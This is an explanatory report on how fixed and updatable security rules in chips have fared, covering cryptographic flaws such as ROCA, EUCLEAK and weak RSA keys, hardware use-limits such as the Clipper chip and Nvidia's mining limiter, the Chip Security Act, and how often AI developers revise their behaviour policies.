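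## Comparisons: cryptographic flaws in devices with and without updates

Even flawless boot code on a flawless processor relies on the mathematical assumption that nobody can work out the secret signing key from the public key in the chip. In RSA, the best-known signature scheme, the public key contains a number *N* = *p* × *q*, where *p* and *q* are large secret primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but factoring *N* to recover them should take far longer than anyone can wait. Someone who factors *N* can sign any software, and every chip that trusts the key will accept it.

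This assumption has failed several times, sometimes in devices that makers could update and in similar ones that they could not.

### ROCA in Estonia's identity cards

In October 2017 a group of mainly Czech researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a software library inside security chips from the German company Infineon. CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), the researchers' own summary, explains that the library generated RSA keys from primes that followed a pattern, which made the modulus much easier to factor than its length suggested. According to CERT/CC, an attacker needs only the public key, not physical access to the device. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) estimated that breaking one 2,048-bit key on rented computers would cost $40,300 and take 17 days in the worst case, and half that on average. Breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost at most $76 and take 45 minutes.

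Estonia had issued about 760,000 identity cards with these chips, which people used to sign documents and reach government services online. On 3 November 2017, about two months after the government learned of the flaw, the police suspended the cards' certificates, which link each public key to its owner. The cards remained valid as travel documents but stopped working online until their owners renewed them.

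Owners could renew their cards from home with a card reader. ERR News' *Ratas* reported about 180,000 renewals within a week of the suspension, 144,500 of them remote. Information System Authority's *Half of the suspended ID-cards have been renewed* (2017) put the total at 352,000 by 22 December, with about 268,000 renewed from home and 84,000 in person. About 220,000 of the remaining cards had been used online that year, and the owners of the other nearly 190,000 had little reason to hurry. Estonia kept renewal open until 31 March 2018 and permanently revoked any certificates that had not been renewed the next day.

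The flaw affected only how the chips generated RSA keys. CERT/CC notes that elliptic-curve keys were unaffected and that the chips could safely use RSA keys made elsewhere. Replacing a card's key with either kind could therefore make the card safe, even if the faulty routine stayed on the chip.

ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely* explains that some cards predated the remote update system, so their owners had to visit a service point. The police extended opening hours and set up temporary counters in shopping centres. Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* reports no known case of anyone abusing the flaw. Each card had its own key, so breaking 760,000 keys of 2,048 bits would have cost about $15 billion at CERT-EU's average price, but breaking only the key behind one minister's signature would have cost about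 $20,000.

Some of Yubico's YubiKeys, which are small USB keys for logging in to accounts, contained the same Infineon library. Yubico could not update them, so it replaced affected keys. It is unclear how many it replaced or how long this took. A participant in the forum discussion *Yubikey firmware is not upgradeable* recalls Yubico replacing keys after a vulnerability and hopes it would do so again, but does not name ROCA.

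This is the closest comparison available, since the flaw was identical, but Estonia had advantages besides updates. It knew who held every card and could switch off the unrepaired ones centrally, which gave their owners a strong reason to act. A company that sells keys through shops may not know who has them. The Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* adds that Estonia could suspend certificates, whereas other countries with the same chips had to revoke them. Without updates, most of the 268,000 people who renewed from home would probably have had to wait for a new card. Suspension protected everyone else and would have worked without updates.

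### EUCLEAK and Yubico's case against updates

Infineon's library had another flaw, EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab reported to Yubico on 19 April 2024. It affects ECDSA, the elliptic-curve method that Sony misused on the PlayStation 3. Infineon's library did choose a fresh secret number for each signature, but Roche's paper *EUCLEAK* explains that the time taken by one later calculation depends on that number. An attacker who measures the chip closely enough can recover the signing key and copy the YubiKey.

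Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rates the flaw 4.9 out of 10, because an attacker needs the key in hand, special equipment and knowledge of the accounts they want to enter. The flaw affects YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than 5.7. Yubico began selling devices with version 5.7, which uses the company's own library, on 21 May 2024, 32 days after Roche's report. New buyers therefore had devices without the flaw more than three months before the public heard of it. CyberInsider's *Yubico discloses unfixable cryptographic flaw on some YubiKeys* notes that existing devices stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

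The flaw was present despite formal evaluation of Infineon's chips. Roche's talk charts the security certifications they received from 2009 to 2024. NinjaLab believes that every Infineon security chip running the library is vulnerable, including those in electronic passports and cars, but it had not tested the attack on those products.

Yubico says it forbids updates because an attacker could use access to the firmware to compromise the key (quoted in heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*). Ten years earlier, during a scare about malicious reprogramming of USB devices, Yubico (2014) warned that attacks on devices that receive updates over a network could spread much further than attacks carried out through one USB port at a time.

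Yubico's policy of not allowing firmware updates looks fairly reasonable in the case of EUCLEAK. That attack requires stealing or borrowing each YubiKey, while a thief who obtained an update key might reach thousands of them remotely. An affected YubiKey still stops phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into logging in to a fake website. The policy looks worse in the case of ROCA, which attackers could exploit remotely using a public key. Yubico's competitor Nitrokey does allow firmware updates, according to heise online.

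Two flaws from November 2026 show more clearly the difference between devices that can be fixed by an update and devices that can't. *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* (Ferreira, 2026) describes attacks on the PIN that protects an encrypted Windows disk. The attacks cut the time needed to try every six-digit PIN from 19 years to at most 20 days. Affected AMD machines probably need new start-up firmware, but those that depend on Winbond's memory chips need new hardware.

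### Keys that became too short

Texas Instruments used RSA signatures with 512-bit keys to control which operating systems its graphing calculators would accept. In 2009 a hobbyist factored the key for the TI-83 Plus, reportedly in 73 days on a single computer (Lloyd, 2009, *512 bit RSA key used for TI 83+ auth cracked*). Volunteers then worked together to factor the keys for other models and published them. Schneier on Security's *Texas Instruments Signing Keys Broken* (2009) records that the company threatened websites with legal action, but too late to keep the keys secret.

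The calculators were vulnerable because Texas Instruments had chosen a key that was too short, not because of a coding mistake like the Switch's or a leak by the company. Shostack + Friends Blog (2009) cites a warning from a 1990s factoring project that any organisation with a few million dollars and a few months could break a 512-bit key; by 2009, one patient person could do it.

Every calculator of a given model trusted the same key, so 73 days of computing was enough to unlock all of them, whereas an attacker had to pay to break each of Estonia's cards separately. AI chips with a permanent rule would resemble the calculators. Forging the rule-maker's signature might be very expensive, but using the forgery on ten thousand chips would cost almost nothing extra. Updates would not have helped Texas Instruments much, because owners who wanted to run their own software had no reason to install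 them.

Researchers have since factored RSA numbers much longer than 512 bits, including an 829-bit number in 2020. PostQuantum.com reported the factoring of an 896-bit one in September 2026. Experts generally consider 1,024-bit keys too short to withstand a well-funded attacker.

These results did not break RSA at the key lengths now recommended. By the usual formula for the best published method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1,024-bit one. That margin would disappear if somebody found a much better method or built a large quantum computer, which could factor such numbers far faster than ordinary computers can.

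The owner of a large fleet of AI chips might use the fleet's computing power to attack a short key that restricts the chips.

### Certificates with an end date

Microsoft has been replacing the Secure Boot certificates on Windows PCs, mostly through ordinary Windows updates. It issued the original certificates in 2011, and they began to expire in June 2026. The replacements are dated 2023. This planned replacement is separate from Microsoft's revocation of the boot managers that BlackLotus exploited, although both depend on the new certificates.

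Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) states that PCs that missed the update still start and operate normally. However, they lose future protection, a condition that Petri's *Microsoft Refreshes Secure Boot Root of Trust Ahead of 2026 Certificate Expirations* describes as a "degraded security state". Once the old certificate has expired, Microsoft cannot use it to sign new lists of banned boot software. A PC without the replacement may therefore continue to accept a program that Microsoft later finds dangerous, as Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears* explains.

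Most machines built since 2024 came with the new Secure Boot certificates. Some older ones need a firmware update from their manufacturer before they can receive them. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026* reports that Windows 10 machines without paid or extended support do not get the new certificates.

An AI chip designer who set an expiry date for a rule's signing key would have to decide what the chip does after that date. If the chip keeps working, as these PCs do, an owner who prefers the old rule can keep it by refusing updates. If the chip stops working, a missed renewal can shut down a data centre.

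### The doubts about P-256

On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). They did not name the affected systems, but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government networks to check for several methods, including most elliptic curves smaller than P-384. This covers P-256, one of the most widely used curves.

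Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought, noting that the NSA lists them as a concern but accepts RSA for now. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, finds it odd that the NSA allows 2,048-bit RSA for some old equipment but makes no such exception for P-256, which experts had rated as stronger. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, cites the security writer Bruce Schneier, who says a reliable source told him P-256 was broken. Nobody has published an attack or its cost, so a break remains a strong suspicion for P-256 and a weaker one for other 256-bit curves.

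Software makers acted within days. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites. About a quarter of current web certificates depend on such keys, according to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026). Nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline, and most site owners won't notice when their hosting companies renew them.

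Owners of fixed hardware have fewer options. Garrett writes that most TPMs (security chips that store a PC's keys) more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256, and that RSA is much slower at signing. Petersson points out that a YubiKey cannot gain a new algorithm after it leaves the factory. A YubiKey can use P-384 for website logins only if it has firmware 5.6 or later and the website accepts P-384.

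A weakened curve might still be good enough for some of these devices. Garrett estimates that physically extracting a key from a TPM costs at most tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking the P-256 curve costs more, doing so is not yet the cheapest way to get the key. But this reasoning is not very reassuring for a signing key shared by every AI chip of one model.

### What the lattice results broke

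The usual defense against attacks by quantum computers is post-quantum cryptography. Its leading signature standard, ML-DSA, relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. ML-DSA uses a structured lattice, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes keys smaller, but attackers may be able to exploit that pattern.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain structured-lattice problems. A group of cryptographers who had seen the work two weeks earlier assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They explain that for a fixed number of blocks in the lattice, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n* to the power log *n*, where *n* is the block size. Larger blocks therefore add much less security than experts had believed. ML-DSA, however, keeps *n* at 256 and becomes stronger by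 adding blocks.

At the sizes people use, the new attack is slower than the old ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA. For comparison, a training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 2⁸⁶ operations. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and some of its results strengthened the case for lattices without the special structure. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

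CIRG nevertheless expects researchers to improve the attack soon. Doubts about structured lattices also predate this result. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued in June that a well-known security proof for one such family starts from an assumption that no expert would now recommend relying on.

HAWK, another lattice scheme, was a candidate for a future signature standard until Anthropic published an attack on it in July 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack cut the estimated work to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ for the smallest version, a factor of about 67 million. For the next size up, the work fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still impractical. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June and withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the announcement. HAWK had been open to public attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert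 review. No product in use depended on it, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), but a manufacturer that had written it into a boot ROM could not have removed it.

### Choosing a signature scheme for life

| Scheme | What it relies on | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, 512 to 896 bits | Factoring | Researchers factored 829 bits in 2020; PostQuantum.com reported 896 bits in September 2026 |
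| RSA, 1,024 bits | Factoring | Generally considered too short to withstand a well-funded attacker |
| RSA, 3,072 bits | Factoring | No published break; a large quantum computer would break it |
| P-256 | Elliptic curves | Suspected weakness, with no published attack |
| P-384 | Elliptic curves | The NSA accepts it for now; a large quantum computer would break it |
| HAWK | Structured lattices | Weakened in July 2026; its designers withdrew it |
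| ML-DSA | Structured lattices | The new quantum attack is far from practical |
| SLH-DSA | Hash functions | None of these results applies to it |

CIRG advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and to make every scheme easy to replace. A designer of permanent boot code cannot follow the last recommendation, so the first two matter more. Petrie and colleagues also want quantum-resistant signatures in flexHEG designs.

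Hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA are probably the safest single choice. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and forging these signatures requires breaking that function. Secure boot already depends on hash functions, because the chip checks a signature on the firmware's fingerprint and often stores a fingerprint of the public key in its fuses. A hash-based scheme therefore adds few new assumptions that could fail later.

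SLH-DSA's main drawback is the size of its signatures, which take 7,856 bytes in the most compact standard version, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA and 64 for P-256. That would be a burden for a website handling thousands of connections a second, but a chip checks only a few signatures each time it starts. Some older hash-based schemes carry a different risk, because the signer must never use the same one-time key twice. SLH-DSA removes that requirement, which seems wise given that Sony repeated numbers that should have been used only once.

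A designer could also make the chip require two valid signatures, one hash-based and one from ML-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both. Suppose, with invented figures, that each scheme has a 5% chance of failing during the chip's life. If the failures were independent, the chance of both schemes failing would be 0.25%. They may not be entirely independent now that the same AI models are searching for weaknesses in many schemes, but relying on two different kinds of mathematics should still be safer than relying on one.

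The second check needs more permanent code, which could contain a mistake. The manufacturer also has to look after two signing keys, and losing either would end updates for every chip already sold.

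## Historical cases: limits on use built into chips

A limit on use restricts what owners can do with a chip even when they run approved software, whereas secure boot restricts only whose software the chip will run. People are more likely to argue about whether a limit on use should exist. The history of these limits is therefore better evidence about wrong rules than the history of locked phones and consoles.

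Three limits of this kind have already become obsolete. One was the US government's Clipper chip, which gave investigators access to encrypted telephone calls. Nvidia built the other two. It added a limiter to its graphics cards to slow cryptocurrency mining, and later slowed the links on two AI chips, the A800 and H800, to satisfy US export rules. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a new kind of check, on the location of exported AI chips.

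| Case | Who set the rule | What was permanent | What went wrong | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996 | The White House and the NSA | The access mechanism and a secret cipher | Users could evade the access, and buyers rejected the whole idea | The government, but only in new chips |
| Mining limiter, 2021 to 2022 | Nvidia | The chip's identity and its check on firmware signatures | Nvidia released a driver without the limit, miners found ways round it, and then the mining ended | Nvidia, with a new driver |
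| A800 and H800, 2022 to 2023 | The US Commerce Department set the threshold and Nvidia chose how to meet it | The slower link | The department stopped using link speed as a test | By Nvidia's account, nobody |
| Chip Security Act, pending | Congress and the Commerce Department | Possibly nothing new | Not yet in force | The Commerce Department, by changing its regulations |

### The Clipper chip

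The White House announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. Strong encryption was about to reach ordinary telephones, and officials feared that the police would no longer understand the calls they had a court order to tap. The NSA had designed a strong cipher called Skipjack, and the government offered it to telephone makers in a tamper-resistant chip that also gave investigators a way to decrypt calls.

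Each Clipper chip contained a secret key, and two government agencies each kept half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key, together with the chip's serial number and a short checksum. An investigator with a court order could read the serial number, collect the two halves from the agencies and decrypt the call. The receiving chip would decrypt the call only if the checksum was correct. Because the chip's encryption algorithm, Skipjack, was secret, nobody could easily build a compatible phone that left the field out.

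Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the checksum was too short. He showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that a user could create a false field that the other chip would accept but investigators could not use. The user could then use the NSA's strong cipher without giving the government access. Blaze's test equipment took about 42 minutes on average to create one false field, which was too slow for most phone calls but not for e-mail. The NSA replied that people who wanted to avoid a wiretap would probably choose simpler methods.

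The NSA was probably right, but this was also a good argument against the chip. Nobody had to use Clipper, so a criminal could buy other encryption, or encrypt a message with different software before the chip handled it. The government's access would then mainly expose people who weren't trying to hide anything. Civil liberties groups also objected to the government holding keys to private conversations. Outside experts could not properly examine the cipher because it was secret, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone if US agencies could decode its calls. In a Time/CNN poll in early 1994, 80% of respondents opposed the chip after hearing what it did.

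Blaze had found a flaw in how Clipper enforced government access, but most of Clipper's critics thought the access itself was wrong. The government could have used a longer checksum in new chips, but this would have made its access more reliable, which the critics wanted even less.

In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore told Representative Maria Cantwell that the administration was open to a replacement for the Clipper chip that could run in software, firmware or hardware and would not need a secret cipher. Clipper was defunct by 1996. Owners of Clipper phones could not remove the government's access, but this permanent mistake did little lasting harm because the product failed before many people outside the government had bought one.

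### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, gamers struggled to buy graphics cards because so many people wanted them for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners earned new coins by repeating the same kind of calculation, which graphics cards did well. On 18 February, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, which it said would leave more cards for gamers. It also announced a separate line of processors for miners, so it had a commercial reason to divide the market.

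This is the closest of the four cases to a limit on AI training, because the card had to detect what kind of computation its owner was running.

A company spokesman, Bryan Del Rizzo, said the limit was not only in the driver, the software through which an operating system uses the card. The driver, the chip and the card's firmware performed a "secure handshake" to prevent anyone from removing the limit. Less than a month after the card went on sale, Nvidia accidentally removed the limit by releasing a test driver with internal development code that switched it off in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and the cards accepted it because Nvidia had signed it.

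The mistake resembles the rollback problem in phones, where an old signature stays valid after the manufacturer regrets the release. Nvidia's remedy was also similar. In May 2021 it began shipping RTX 3060 cards with a revised chip that needed a newer driver, so the leaked driver would not work on them. Cards already sold could still use it. Nvidia also added the limiter to new units of several faster cards and labelled those units "Lite Hash Rate".

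Miners then found ways round the limiter that did not need Nvidia's mistake. By August 2021 one mining program could run the newer limited cards at about 70% of full speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could run them at full speed. These programs exploited weaknesses in how the cards recognised mining, without forging Nvidia's signature. A formal proof of the signature check would not have revealed this kind of flaw, and a chip that had to distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work might have it too.

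The limiter also exposed Nvidia to extortion. In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ stole files from the company and demanded that it remove the limiter from its cards. Anyone who can update a rule has to expect this kind of pressure. Nvidia did not publicly give in. Other criminals later used two stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malicious software.

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining, which removed most of the limiter's purpose. The following month, technology sites found that Nvidia's latest driver let the limited cards mine at full speed. The limiter had lasted about 20 months, and Nvidia removed it with an ordinary download.

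If Nvidia had put the whole limiter in ROM, every one of these cards would still have it. The harm would probably have been modest, since most owners never mined and the largest currency that depended on this kind of calculation had stopped using it. But Nvidia's quick correction may not be typical, because by October 2022 the company had nothing to gain from keeping the limiter. Officials might take longer to agree to remove an outdated rule, particularly if some still supported it.

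It is unclear how much the limiter helped gamers while it lasted, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Cards stayed scarce and expensive through much of 2021, and prices fell in 2022 as cryptocurrencies lost value.

### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 export rule applied to a chip only if it met the 600-gigabyte link threshold and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 can perform 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992.

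Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering either the link speed or the computing speed. It lowered only the link speed, first in the A800 and then, in 2023, in the H800, a version of its more powerful H100.

| Chip | Link, in gigabytes per second | Performance score | Licence needed for China under the October 2022 rule | Licence needed for China under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
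| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | About 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | About 15,800 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | About 2,400 | Not yet on sale | No |

A slower link delays training less than these figures might suggest, because chips spend only part of their time exchanging data. Suppose one step of a training run takes 100 milliseconds on H100s, of which the chips spend 90 calculating and 10 waiting for the link. On H800s the wait becomes 10 × 900/400 = 22.5 milliseconds, so the whole step takes 112.5 milliseconds, only 12.5% longer, even though the link is less than half as fast. Some kinds of training depend more heavily on the link and would slow down more, while good software can reduce the delay.

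The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its December 2024 technical report. DeepSeek's engineers designed the model to send less data between groups of chips and used part of each chip's processing capacity to manage communication. They trained a very capable model without needing to defeat the limit.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed link speed from its test. It judged the most powerful chips by performance score alone, and somewhat weaker ones by both that score and the score per unit of chip area. The A800 and H800 now needed licences, because Nvidia had not reduced their computing speed. The rule was due to take effect after 30 days, but the government told Nvidia on 23 October that it applied to these chips immediately.

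The new rule changed which chips Nvidia could sell, but it had no effect on the A800s and H800s already in Chinese data centres. Those chips kept the computing speed that Washington had decided was too high, along with slow links designed for a test that no longer existed. Nvidia later sold a workstation version of the A800 in the United States and other countries, where the export rule had never required a slow link, but its link still ran at 400 gigabytes per second.

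Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a link that ran at the full 900 gigabytes per second but only about 15% of the H100's score. A Chinese company could therefore own both H20s and H800s, which had fast computing and slow links because they were designed for an earlier year's rule. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well, citing its memory and link bandwidth, although the department had dropped link speed as a reason for restriction 18 months earlier.

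The policy has since loosened in some ways. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the US government allows sales of the H200 to China case by case, although Nvidia has stopped making them. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has a full-speed link. Chinese owners' H800s therefore still have the 2022 limit built in, even though the US government has been willing to consider licences for a better chip without it.

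The main mistake in 2022 was that the rule was too loose. A signed update might have let officials tighten the limits on chips already in China, but only if the chips had required the update to keep working. It might also have let them speed up the slow link in countries where the limit served no purpose. Nvidia would probably have struggled to sell such chips in China, since buyers would have had to accept that the US government could weaken the chips at any time.

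### The Chip Security Act

Export rules have little effect if smugglers can get round them. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion into China in 2024. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged to Congress in early December 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up there.

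Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version. The original text, published by the House China Select Committee, would have required exporters to fit advanced chips with location verification within 180 days. It also suggested that better detection of smuggling could let the government relax controls on sales to friendly countries.

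The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows the required mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Gore offered much the same flexibility after Clipper ran into trouble.

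The Commerce Department could therefore satisfy the law without changing any chip. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an estimate from Congress's budget office, mentions on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. CBO expects the department to need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031.

The most technical option is a "ping", in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that takes *t* seconds means the chip is at most 100,000 × *t* kilometres away. A reply within 0.8 milliseconds means the chip is within 80 kilometres of the server, which is about the 50-mile precision that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel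 faster.

The server also has to identify which chip replied, using a secret key inside the chip. If somebody extracts that key, another machine could reply in the chip's place. Companies can correct the software that handles the ping, but they cannot replace a key stored in fuses.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that pings backed by physical inspections would be the most robust approach. It says they would probably produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before the government makes any of them compulsory. A trial period would give officials a chance to find a bad rule before it applied to every exported chip.

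A later version of the bill does more to avoid permanence. The text that Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, does not authorise officials to require a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop it working outside a permitted area. Nor does it let them order a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The Commerce Department would have to review the mechanisms every year for three years, starting within two years of the law's passage. The reviews would have to consider whether a mechanism could introduce new vulnerabilities and what it would cost to defeat at scale. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US companies and conflicted with national security.

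A rule that officials can change may still go out of date if they change it slowly. Rehman points out that in the March text the basic requirement takes effect up to a year after the law passes, instead of 180 days. The Commerce Department has up to two years from the law's passage to assess improvements and another two to require them, so a better mechanism might not become compulsory for about four years. By comparison, the department replaced the export rule that led to the A800 in one year.

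The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other export measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Beijing objected that the curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the measures what Politico called "a significant endorsement" (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. The final text had yet to be released, and both chambers still had to pass it.

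### Nvidia's objection and Foster's account

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's objection to built-in controls in a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a control hard-coded into a chip creates a single point of failure that hostile governments and criminals would try to exploit, and that the chip's owner could not remove. He cited Clipper as a historical warning. He did not object to optional software, such as a service for finding a lost phone, because the user controls it.

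Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this publicly. Less than a week earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. In 2021, Nvidia had also sold chips with a built-in limit, which it defended as hard to remove.

Reber's argument is still strong against a permanent kill switch. The boot ROM cases show that even skilled manufacturers ship mistakes they cannot repair, and a mistake in a kill switch might let an attacker shut down every chip of one model. The argument is much weaker against inspections or a location check in software, which a company could patch or withdraw. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes this reply, quoting Nvidia's own statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". It adds that Clipper exposed the content of calls, whereas a ping would reveal only a chip's approximate location.

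The distinction seems right, although it depends on which mechanism officials choose. Users would not fully control a location check that the government requires. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that any compulsory location check could weaken the systems that rely on these chips. Shao (2026), in a law journal note, calls the bill well-intentioned but poorly framed and criticises its ambiguous language. Ambiguity lets officials correct a poor choice of mechanism but also makes the rule harder for companies to predict.

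Supporters think doing nothing is riskier. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the country needs confidence that exported chips "don’t end up in the hands of the Chinese military". FDD Action (2026), another advocacy group that backs the bill, also presents it as part of an AI arms race with China.

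Companies have disagreed about whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises a November interview with MIT Technology Review in which Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment.

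Foster sponsors the bill, so he is not neutral, but other evidence supports him. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and mentions working prototypes on H100 chips. Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. None of this shows that the checks would withstand a determined smuggler.

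Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. A mistake in that rule could stop legitimate work, whereas a mistaken location report would normally lead to an investigation first.

### How quickly the rules aged

The export test behind the A800 lasted a year, the mining limiter about 20 months and Clipper about three years. Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, so all three rules failed or became obsolete within the planned life of a modern AI server. These cases show that a use limit can become outdated long before the hardware wears out.

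Changes outside the chip often determined whether a limit stayed useful. Ethereum's developers ended the mining that Nvidia had restricted, and the Commerce Department changed its rule on link speed. Testing before release would not have prevented either change. Clipper is different because critics had objected to it from the start. Blaze's discovery made the chip look worse, but it might well have failed anyway.

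Three finished cases can't show how often built-in limits go wrong, and these are well known partly because they failed. Limits that work get less attention. Many photocopiers are built not to copy banknotes, and few people complain. Many civilian GPS receivers stop working at speeds and altitudes typical of missiles, a limit that has lasted for decades. But some manufacturers apply the altitude limit alone, which also disables receivers on hobbyists' weather balloons.

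The cases also differ too much for an average lifetime to be useful. Nvidia imposed the mining limiter for commercial reasons and slowed the A800's link to keep selling to China, while Clipper was meant to help the police. None of them was a safety rule that most of the affected owners wanted. A limit on dangerous AI training might keep more support and so last longer, or it might become outdated sooner because AI changes faster than telephones did. A better sample would include every rule of one kind from a given date, whether or not it failed. AI developers' own safety rules come closer to this, because several companies publish dated versions.

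## AI rules in practice: how often they change, and models fixed in silicon

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their AI models should behave and keep dated records of the changes. Because these rules are in documents, the companies can rewrite them whenever they like. The records give a rough idea of how soon a similar rule built into a chip would have needed correcting.

OpenAI's main document is the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic has a constitution, which sets out the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models, and a Responsible Scaling Policy, which lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the precautions each would require. Governments have also set thresholds, usually for the number of arithmetic operations used in training, above which a developer has extra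 duties.

The scaling policy dates below come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Most of the Model Spec dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and its archive of every Model Spec version since the second. The most recent Model Spec date comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies release notes from company websites.

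| Rule | First version | Known changes up to 5 December 2026 | Longest time unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | 8 May 2024 | 12 February, 11 April, 12 September, 27 October and 18 December 2025; 18 August and 29 October 2026 | 9 months |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | 19 September 2023 | 15 October 2024; 31 March and 14 May 2025; 24 February, 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026 | 13 months |
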